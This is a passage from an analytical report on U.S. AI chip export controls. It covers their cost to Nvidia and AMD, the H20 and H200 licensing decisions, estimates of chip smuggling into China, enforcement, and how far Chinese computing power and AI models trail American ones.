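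Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also questions the choice of countries. There are public reasons for four of them. Press reports have described large rentals to Chinese companies in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Megaspeed is based in Singapore. Bot Mutiny notes that one of the Megaspeed companies BIS blacklisted in November is in Thailand. The case for Brazil is less obvious. Smugglers could also move to an unlisted country, such as India, where an ordinary buyer needs no license.

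Dishonest customers could also try to stay below the threshold by using several providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers, for a total of 7,000, and a provider acting alone would see only a customer within the limit. Training one large model this way would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites closely enough might make them "linked." Inference is much easier to divide, since each data center can run its own copy of the model and answer different users' questions.

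## What have the controls cost American chipmakers?

U.S. export controls have cost Nvidia most of its AI chip business in China, but the company has kept growing because customers elsewhere want more chips than it can supply. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier. AI chips licensed for China brought in about 2 percent of that.

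The size of the loss is uncertain. Nobody knows how much Nvidia would have sold without the controls, and since the summer of 2025 the Chinese government has also been keeping Nvidia's chips out.

### Nvidia's business in China

Customers in China and Hong Kong supplied about 26 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in the last fiscal year before the controls, which ended in late January 2022, according to its annual report. In November 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and the other countries affected by that autumn's rule had consistently supplied about 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue.

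China's share of data center revenue fell from 19 percent in fiscal 2023 to 14 percent in fiscal 2024. But the whole data center business more than tripled between those years, from $15.0 billion to $47.5 billion, according to Belcourt's *NVDA -- FQ1 FY2027 Earnings Review*, so Nvidia's sales to China still grew:

19% × $15.0 billion = about $2.9 billion

14% × $47.5 billion = about $6.7 billion

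For most of that time, Chinese customers could lawfully buy the A800 and H800. The October 2023 rule ended those sales, and Nvidia designed a much weaker replacement, the H20. The table uses figures from Nvidia's results and earnings calls to show what it has earned from AI chips for China in selected quarters since then.

| Quarter ended | Data center revenue | AI chips for China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
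| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | $4.6 billion | 12% |
| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | None | 0% |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | About $50 million | 0.1% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | None | 0% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | Less than $0.9 billion | Under 1% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.2% |

Nvidia also reports sales by billing address. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, when it sold no H20s in China, customers billed in China still spent $2.8 billion, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). Customers billed in Singapore spent $10.1 billion, but Nvidia said those products were almost always shipped elsewhere. It also said that American companies accounted for 99 percent of the revenue from controlled data center products billed there.

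Neither measure captures Chinese demand that reaches Nvidia through other countries. For example, the Indonesian company Indosat bought servers for a Shanghai company to use. Nvidia's revenue from China therefore makes its loss of Chinese business look larger than it is. The remote-access rule of November 2026 could also cost Nvidia sales that it never counted as Chinese.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

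Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside entry 3A090. Paragraph 3A090.b starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at a performance density of 3.2 for less powerful chips. The H20's TPP is about 2,370, and its performance density is about 2.9 because its die is the same size as the H100's. But its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it good at inference, where memory speed often matters more than calculating power.

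On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia it now needed a license to sell the H20 in China. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a company, without publishing a rule. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the requirement took effect (Nvidia, 2025). It then took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell and parts it had agreed to buy.

The charge equaled about a tenth of the quarter's revenue. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell to 60.8 percent. Without the charge it would have been about 71 percent. Nvidia also expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, a page that summarizes its earnings calls. If that estimate was right, the new requirement reduced the quarter's data center revenue by about 16 percent:

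$8 billion ÷ ($41.1 billion + $8 billion) = about 16%

In July 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would grant licenses to sell the H20 in China after all. The next month, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales, and its competitor AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip, the MI308. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a license application.

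The deal produced little money. Chinese regulators had raised security concerns about the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. VectorShift, which summarizes earnings calls, reports that the large orders Nvidia had hoped for never came and that Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The government's 15 percent share of that would have been about $7.5 million.

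### The January 2026 rule

After a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 is nearly seven times that of the H20. Eight months earlier, the government had stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a license.

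The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented the decision through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule kept the license requirement for China and Macau but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
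|---|---|---|
| Limit in the rule | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 |

BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and it evidently set the limits just above the MI325X. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits and still faces a presumption of denial.

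To get a case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

- **Supply.** The exports may not delay any American customer's order for the company's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- **Volume.** The total computing power of a chip model sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount sold for use in the United States since the model's launch.
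- **Users.** The chips may not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and the buyer has to keep such users from reaching them over a network. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote customers from China and seven other places.
- **Trained models.** If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
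- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there, though it can test a sample of the chips.

If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, for example, it could have sent up to 500,000 to China. That limit would rise only slowly, because American customers now mostly buy newer models.

The supply condition seems to conflict with what Nvidia tells investors. Nvidia's license applications had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones, but its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) described all its chips in the cloud as fully used and its growth as limited by supply. Both could be true if Nvidia filled the Chinese orders with H200s it had already made, or from production lines it could not easily switch to newer chips. BIS said it would routinely check exporters' statements but has not published what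 it found.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and BIS still presumes it will deny applications to ship them directly from there to China. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, where the laboratory tests them and Nvidia's sales to China incur a 25 percent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Collecting the money as an import tariff lets the government avoid openly taxing an export or charging for a license, which were lawyers' two objections to the 15 percent deal.

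The rule also treats Chinese companies more favorably at home than abroad. Washington can review an application to send H200s to ByteDance in Beijing case by case. If ByteDance wants to own the same chips in a Malaysian data center, the headquarters rule sets a presumption of denial, even though Washington could inspect that site more easily.

### How many H200s reached China?

Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but by the spring of 2026 Nvidia had still earned nothing from them. China's government wanted its companies to depend less on American technology and withheld permission to import the chips.

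Beijing relaxed its position somewhat that summer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips would use about 840 megawatts.

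The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already passed the American controls, and only the Chinese government was keeping them from the mainland.

Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by then, Reuters reported. Nvidia's revenue gives a rough check on the total. It earned less than $0.9 billion from licensed sales in the quarter that ended in July and $2.4 billion in the next. At $25,000 per chip, the price CSIS gave for an H100:

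$3.3 billion ÷ $25,000 = about 130,000 chips at most

This is far below the reported 600,000, which would have cost $15 billion at the same price. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sales yet, perhaps because customers had not accepted them, or the reported number may be too high. Either way, the mainland had probably received at most about a fifth as many H200s as were waiting in Hong Kong.

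On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. The decision did not change Nvidia's forecasts, which since February 2026 had assumed no revenue from AI chips in China.

### Whose controls caused the loss?

American controls clearly caused the loss in the spring of 2025, when Washington sent a letter that halted H20 sales to China worth billions of dollars a quarter. The losses since that summer are harder to attribute. Washington has since allowed sales of the H20 and then the much better H200, but Beijing has blocked or discouraged most purchases of both. Even if the United States had dropped its controls on the H200 entirely in 2026, Nvidia might not have sold many more.

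Critics of the controls argue that Beijing's policy is a response to them. After Washington had cut off one chip after another, China had good reason to doubt that the U.S. would keep allowing H200 sales. This probably explains some, but not all, of Beijing's reluctance. China had already made technological self-reliance a national priority in its five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, before the chip controls existed (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

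Beijing has also limited imports of American chips, letting in enough H200s to ease its companies' shortage while protecting most of the market for Chinese chipmakers.

### AMD

AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, but the April 2025 license requirement cost it about as much in proportion to revenue. AMD took charges of about $800 million on its MI308 chip, roughly a tenth of its revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2025. After getting licenses, it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025 and told investors to expect about $100 million in the next quarter.

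AMD was also growing quickly outside China, so the lost sales slowed its growth without reversing it. But AMD has more at stake than those sales. Nvidia already has customers and software developers almost everywhere, while AMD is still trying to win them. China would have been a good place to do so because it is a large market where companies struggle to get Nvidia's chips.

### What studies of American companies have found

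A 2024 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York measured how American suppliers' shares performed after the U.S. government put one of their Chinese customers on an export control list. Over the following weeks, the average supplier's shares did about 2.5 percent worse than expected, a loss of around $857 million in market value. The total loss for all affected suppliers was about $130 billion.

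The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They became more likely to stop dealing with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business with customers in the United States or friendly countries.

These are observed effects, so they deserve more weight than a forecast. But the study covers restrictions on particular Chinese customers, and many of those restrictions predate the AI boom. A supplier of ordinary electronic parts that loses Huawei may have no one else to sell to, whereas Nvidia has had other customers waiting to buy.

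A CSIS study of 30 semiconductor companies found no evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. This is consistent with the New York Fed's results, because a company with falling profits can protect its research by cutting costs elsewhere. However, a modest loss caused by the controls would be hard to detect in such a small sample, especially because a surge in AI spending began within weeks of the October 2022 rule.

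The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, simulated a much more drastic scenario, in which American companies lose all their semiconductor sales to China. They lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, and their research spending falls by about $14 billion, or roughly a quarter. This result depends heavily on the assumption that companies would cut research in line with revenue. The simulation also covers every kind of chip, including the ordinary ones in cars and phones that American companies can still sell to most Chinese customers. ITIF's figures therefore describe a possible future policy and are of little use for estimating what the AI chip controls have cost so far.

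Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues more broadly that well-designed rules seldom hold back innovation, and cites research finding that environmental regulation had only small effects on competitiveness. That evidence is a poor guide to export controls, because they cut companies off from some of their customers, which a rule requiring factories to install filters does not do.

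### Have lost sales reduced research?

Opponents of the controls argue that chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, so losing the Chinese market leaves them less to spend on the next generation of chips. By this argument, the controls would cut China off from American chips but also reduce the United States' lead in designing them.

Nvidia's accounts do not support this argument so far. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion, up 57 percent from a year earlier. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, and its board had just approved another $150 billion of buybacks. Nvidia could easily have paid for another few billion dollars of research if it had seen a use for it, so more revenue from China would probably have gone mainly to shareholders.

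Nvidia's spending also does not follow its revenue as ITIF's model assumes. Its operating expenses grew that year, but revenue grew faster, so expenses fell from about 10 percent of revenue to 8 percent. Lower sales would have raised that percentage without necessarily reducing the amount spent.

The argument is stronger for companies that depend on each year's sales to finance their research. The New York Fed's study suggests that many suppliers are in this position, and Nvidia could be too if spending on AI fell sharply. A chip takes years to design, so research cuts during a slump would affect Nvidia's products long afterward.

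### Have the controls weakened Nvidia's hold on software?

Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools. Moving a program to another company's chips can take a lot of work, so developers who know CUDA tend to keep buying Nvidia's chips, and new developers learn it because so much software already uses it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has long argued that the controls will break this cycle in China by encouraging domestic alternatives and shutting American companies out. Chinese programmers would learn Huawei's tools and improve them, and Huawei could then offer a better product abroad.

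Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted "forks," the copies that developers make of a project to change it. Around major American policy announcements, including export controls, weekly forks of projects related to large language models rose by 14.3 per 100 projects among Chinese developers and by 1.2 per 100 among American developers. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also turned more toward techniques that save computing power, such as compressing models.

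Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Chinese developers turn to open technology when they are less sure of getting American products. The timing fits, but other causes are possible. ChatGPT came out seven weeks after the October 2022 rule, and developers in the two countries may have reacted differently to it and to the open models that followed, which makes American developers an imperfect comparison group.

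The study also measures interest in open AI models, not in rival chips. Open models generally run well on Nvidia's hardware. In August 2026, Nvidia named the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi among those that use its hardware, and Huang said nearly all open models did. A Chinese developer who switches from a closed American model to Qwen may still be using Nvidia's CUDA software.

Nvidia also still has some hold on Chinese developers through the chips it sold them before the controls tightened and the ones they rent abroad. Selling H200s would have strengthened that hold, which was one reason the U.S. government allowed the sales, but American licenses cannot keep Chinese programmers on CUDA if China's government blocks the imports.

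Nvidia's current revenue is not enough to judge whether the controls have harmed American chipmakers, because any damage would come slowly. Chinese companies would first have to build good software for their own chips and then persuade foreign customers to adopt it. By the time Nvidia lost sales in Brazil or Indonesia for this reason, it might be too late to win Chinese developers back.

### Are the refused chips sold elsewhere?

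Supporters of the controls reply that Nvidia loses little while its chips are scarce. If it can make 100 chips and customers outside China want 120, it will sell all 100 whether or not Chinese companies can buy any. If it sold 20 of them to China, other customers would get only 80.

Nvidia's statements support this. In November 2025, Nvidia (2025) said that "cloud GPUs are sold out." In August 2026, it said that its customers' plans would let its revenue double in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, but that it could supply only enough for about 70 percent growth. It expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that year. In November, it raised its growth forecast to 75 percent (Wheatley, 2026).

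Nvidia's results and its forecast for the final quarter put its revenue for fiscal 2027 at about $424 billion. If demand could still double that figure, the gap between what customers outside China want and what Nvidia can supply would be:

(100% − 75%) × $424 billion = about $106 billion

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. He had an incentive to estimate high because he wanted permission to sell there, but even if the figure is right, Nvidia has about twice as much unmet demand elsewhere.

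Sales to China were also less profitable than Nvidia's other business. The company said in August that its H200 shipments lowered its overall gross margin, and the 25 percent tariff was probably one reason. If an H200 for China used memory or factory capacity that could have gone into a newer chip for an American customer, selling it might have reduced Nvidia's profit.

The argument does not work for every chip. Nvidia built the H20 for China, and when the government stopped the sales in April 2025, few other customers wanted a chip with so little computing power. The $4.5 billion charge was a real loss that the shortage did not prevent. Much of it resulted from how suddenly the government acted, because Nvidia could have cut its orders for parts if it had known the requirement was coming.

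Over several years, supply also depends on how much Nvidia expects to sell. It reserves factory capacity and memory long in advance, and it could have reserved more if it had been able to count on Chinese customers, though some suppliers might not have been able to provide more. In 2026, memory makers could not keep up with demand even at sharply higher prices, but a shortage in one year does not prove that Nvidia would have made the same number of chips if it had been able to sell to China all along.

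Excluding Chinese buyers also probably keeps Nvidia's prices somewhat lower than they would otherwise be, because fewer companies compete for each chip. Part of what the controls cost Nvidia therefore goes to American cloud companies and AI developers as savings.

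## Have the controls limited China's computing power?

The controls have very likely left China with less AI computing power than it would otherwise have, mainly by keeping out the best chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The effect on Chinese AI models is much less clear, because the best of them are only months behind their American rivals.

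Fewer legal chip exports may not weaken China's models, because Chinese companies can also buy smuggled chips, rent chips abroad, and learn from models that others have built.

### How many chips were smuggled?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published the first detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling into China in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It put the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS (2023) had expected only hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, to be smuggled in 2023.

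The 2025 estimate comes from a simulation. The researchers chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They then drew random values from those ranges many times to see how the totals varied. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They considered these data unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several can advertise the same ones.

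Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the count through 2025 using two calculations. One starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and press investigations, went missing outside China. If investigators and reporters noticed a quarter of all diversion, the total would be about 1.1 million. Epoch AI lowered this to a median estimate of about 530,000 because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China.

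The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal there, so the market is fairly visible. If 75 sellers each sold 2,000 chips in a year, for example, the total would be 150,000. The median estimate from this method was about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows the combined results of both calculations.

| Year | Chips smuggled (median) | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 percent range, H100-equivalents |
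|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Both years | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Computing power rose faster than the number of chips because smugglers switched to newer models. The medians for the two years do not add up exactly to the combined median, which is normal for simulated ranges.

The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thought the share detected could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Alleged diversion by employees of the server maker Supermicro and by Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing, makes up almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 in Epoch's count of known cases. If Megaspeed turns out to have kept all its chips, the count falls by about 40 percent.

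Another analyst, Aqib Zakaria, had estimated about 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, well within Epoch AI's range. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling. That amount would buy at most about 130,000 H100s at $25,000 each. However, two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, for example if one records where goods were made and the other records where they were last shipped from.

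Smuggling on this scale shows that chips get past the controls, but also that the controls restrict supply. One buyer reportedly paid $120 million for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Buyers would have little reason to pay that much, or to hide the shipment, if they could easily get the chips legally.

### Prosecutions and enforcement

The Justice Department's largest case so far concerns Supermicro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In 2026, prosecutors charged several of its employees, including an executive, with sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was redirecting them to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI infers from other passages that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth reached China. The table compares the case with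 three smaller ones from 2025, using Epoch AI's conversions.

| U.S. case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | About 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 |

The Hao Global figure comes from a plea deal and covers chips believed to have reached China. Most of the other allegations had not been proved in court when Epoch AI compiled its list in April 2026. Singapore has separately charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

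Prosecutions reveal chip smuggling late and incompletely. BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the case public, so other undisclosed investigations may be under way. But one successful case can uncover years of earlier shipments, which makes smuggling easier to measure afterward than to stop as it happens.

BIS has little money for enforcing export controls. CNAS put the agency's whole budget at $191 million in mid-2025, with about $55 million for export enforcement. Enforcement funding had fallen in real terms even as BIS took on the Russia sanctions and the chip rules after 2022. The amount involved in the Supermicro indictment alone is about 45 times the enforcement budget. The White House had asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for fiscal 2026. CNAS argued that the increase would probably pay for itself in fines, since several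 of the documented cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million.

CNAS also recommended rewards for whistleblowers and software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would require a location mechanism on advanced chips and make exporters report diversion or tampering, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. A trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google opposes the Cotton bill, arguing that foreign customers would trust American products less if Washington appeared to control them.

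Customers may react as the objection predicts, but the checks would show how many chips are no longer where their owners say they are, a figure missing from every smuggling estimate.

### How much computing power does China have?

Epoch AI estimates each country's share of computing power mainly from customs records. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so shipments from there show where most of the world's supply goes first. Epoch AI then adds the chips China makes for itself.

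Researchers used to rely on lists of known supercomputers, which work badly for China, where companies disclose little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its own list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that the Chinese figures in its chart of computing power by country included only verified systems and were lower bounds. Customs records do not depend on company disclosure, but they may assign a smuggled chip to the country it passed through.

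The American share has been rising. It reached 78 percent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The report also gives China about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, compared with 10 percent by computing power. From these shares one can work out how the average chip in China compares with the average chip elsewhere:

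(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) = about 0.5

China has therefore obtained a substantial number of chips, but they are about half as powerful on average. This is the expected result of rules that limit each chip's performance and don't restrict weaker chips.

Figures in the smuggling study allow a rough check on China's total. According to the study, 300,000 H100-equivalents is a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 brings China's total to almost 1.9 million at the end of 2025, about a third of it smuggled. The study also equates 660,000 with 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies that the world had about 22 million and China had 8 or 9 percent of them. Using the top of the smuggling range would raise China's share to about 13 percent.

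Other recent comparisons are similar. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts U.S. capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times.

All these figures count chips by their rated speed, which favors China somewhat if its chips run further below their ratings in practice than other countries' chips do. Figures based on location also leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A server in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Beijing company uses all of it. A few large rentals could add noticeably to the 1.9 million figure.

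Training a leading model also requires many chips in one place. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Still, at its rated speed, the Horinger site could perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights, in about two weeks.

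### How much of the gap comes from the controls?

The United States would probably have more computing power than China even without export controls, because American companies spend far more. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese AI companies' shortage of computing power to both the controls and a lack of capital.

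The controls also affect how much computing power the money buys. Before the April 2025 license requirement, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. Epoch AI puts their combined power at about 220,000 H100-equivalents:

$18 billion ÷ 220,000 = about $82,000 per H100-equivalent

That is more than three times the price of an H100. The comparison overstates the loss for companies running finished models, because the H20 has fast memory, but it is fairly accurate for training.

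Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated the performance gap between Nvidia chips sold in the United States and those that can be exported to China. That gap narrowed again after the U.S. government approved H200 sales to China. The best chip in their comparison, the B300, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 56,000.

| Rules | Best exportable chip, by TPP | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 limits | About 15,800 | 3.54 times |
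| January 2025 limits, the same as in 2023 | About 2,370 (H20) | 23.6 times |
| After approval of H200 sales | About 15,800 (H200) | 3.54 times |

The first and last gaps are identical because the H800 and the H200 have the same TPP. By this measure, allowing H200 sales undid the whole effect of the 2023 tightening.

A buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so the study also compared prices. A dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much processing performance as a dollar spent on H20s, but only 2.57 times as much as a dollar spent on H200s. These gaps reflect what the rules allowed, and China's actual supply differed. Smuggling and rentals gave Chinese companies better chips than the H20, and Beijing later kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland.

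The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, by a group that forecasts AI development, tries to estimate what Chinese companies really pay. It tentatively concludes that computing power costs them about 60 percent more than it would without the controls. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Together these imply a gap of:

4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times

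Without the higher cost, the same spending would have left a fourfold gap. On these figures, spending explains more of the gap than the controls do, but the two are hard to separate. Chinese companies might have spent much more if they could have bought the best chips freely, and large American budgets also depend on being able to turn money into working data centers.

Future exports could make a bigger difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Exports on that scale would have more than doubled China's stock at the end of 2025, which appears to have been 1.9 million H100-equivalents. This suggests that the remaining limits matter, whichever government is enforcing them.

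Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap created by export controls will last. They note that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the first industrial revolution, but the technology still spread to the United States and continental Europe. Advanced chips may be harder to copy because making them requires a supply chain of specialized machines that are themselves under export control. Still, the British example is a reason to treat today's shares of computing power as a measure of how much the controls have delayed China.

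### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models were probably three to nine months behind the best American ones in late 2026, depending on the measure. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. Kimi was the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Dan Wang estimates that American developers lead by six to nine months overall.

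These figures measure slightly different things. Raschka used scores from a set of general benchmarks, while cybersecurity is a narrower skill that developers may train for more or less intensively. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, and Chinese companies do not publish the weights of every model they make. Both comparisons also leave out unreleased models that companies use internally.

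Chinese developers disagree about how much the chip shortage hurts them. Egan reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Meituan, a delivery and technology company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is technically plausible.

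In 2024, several Chinese start-ups and chip sellers told reporters that restricted chips were easy to get, and one founder guessed that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. That September, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. But a small company may have had no trouble getting a few hundred chips while a leading developer could not get tens of thousands. Developers also have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, which makes their models look more impressive, or to deny one, which reassures investors and pleases a government that wants self-reliance.

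The chips Chinese developers used are better evidence than their statements. CNAS counted 22 notable models trained entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, and only two used Chinese chips. Nearly all the leading Chinese developers therefore still preferred American chips, even when these were restricted or deliberately weakened.

### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

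Many critics argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. They usually cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that used much less computing power than similar Western models. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, a little more than four months after OpenAI's comparable o1.

Testing the argument requires knowing how much less computing power a later model should need anyway. According to Egan, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a developer with half as much computing power could match a leading model after eight months, and one with a quarter as much could match it after 16. Egan concludes that DeepSeek's gains were in line with this trend. DeepSeek could also learn from what OpenAI had already shown to be possible, and many people believe it trained partly on the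 outputs of OpenAI's models (a technique called distillation).

There is some evidence that scarcity changed what Chinese engineers worked on. DeepSeek would have had no reason to work around the H800's slower links if it could have bought unrestricted H100s. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted toward saving computing power, including work on adapting models by changing only a few weights and on fitting models onto small devices.

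But developers with plenty of chips also want to save computing power, because doing so lets them train larger models or serve more customers with the same equipment. Jin and colleagues cite figures showing that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Companies everywhere contributed to that drop. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed vLLM, a widely used program for running models that lets the same hardware handle two to four times as much work.

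A shortage of chips can also slow improvements in efficiency. Engineers find better methods by running many experiments, which all require chips. A team with few chips can run only a few experiments, so it has to guess which ideas are worth testing. When a Chinese developer finds and publishes a better method, American companies can apply it to much larger clusters.

The controls probably pushed Chinese engineers to work on certain problems and may have sped up progress on them. The evidence does not show that Chinese developers built better models than they would have with more and better chips, and Liang evidently did not think they had.

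### What a short lag can and cannot tell us

If computing power alone determined the quality of models, China would be much further behind. According to Egan's trend, a developer with one-seventh of a rival's computing power would need about 22 months to catch up. Matching a leading model after six months would take about 60 percent of the computing power used for the original.

National totals explain part of this difference. The AI Futures Project, which expected China to be only three to six months behind despite having a fifth of America's computing power, notes that both countries' chips are spread among many uses. American companies use a large part of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. A Chinese developer with fewer chips can come close to the size of an American training run by putting a larger share of them into a single run.

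Copying explains another part. Anthropic wants the U.S. government to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models and to tighten the chip controls. It competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in both measures. But if distillation is as useful as Anthropic suggests, a Chinese model could stay only a few months behind American models no matter how many chips its developer had, because each American release would provide new material to learn from.

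The same lag could therefore have different causes. If Chinese models are six months behind, they might have been just as far behind without the controls because their developers had less money. Or they might have caught up, in which case the controls account for the whole lag. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, and even with them, Chinese developers had smuggled chips, rented chips and chips bought before each rule took effect. A longer lag would be just as hard to interpret, since a shortage of capital could have caused it.

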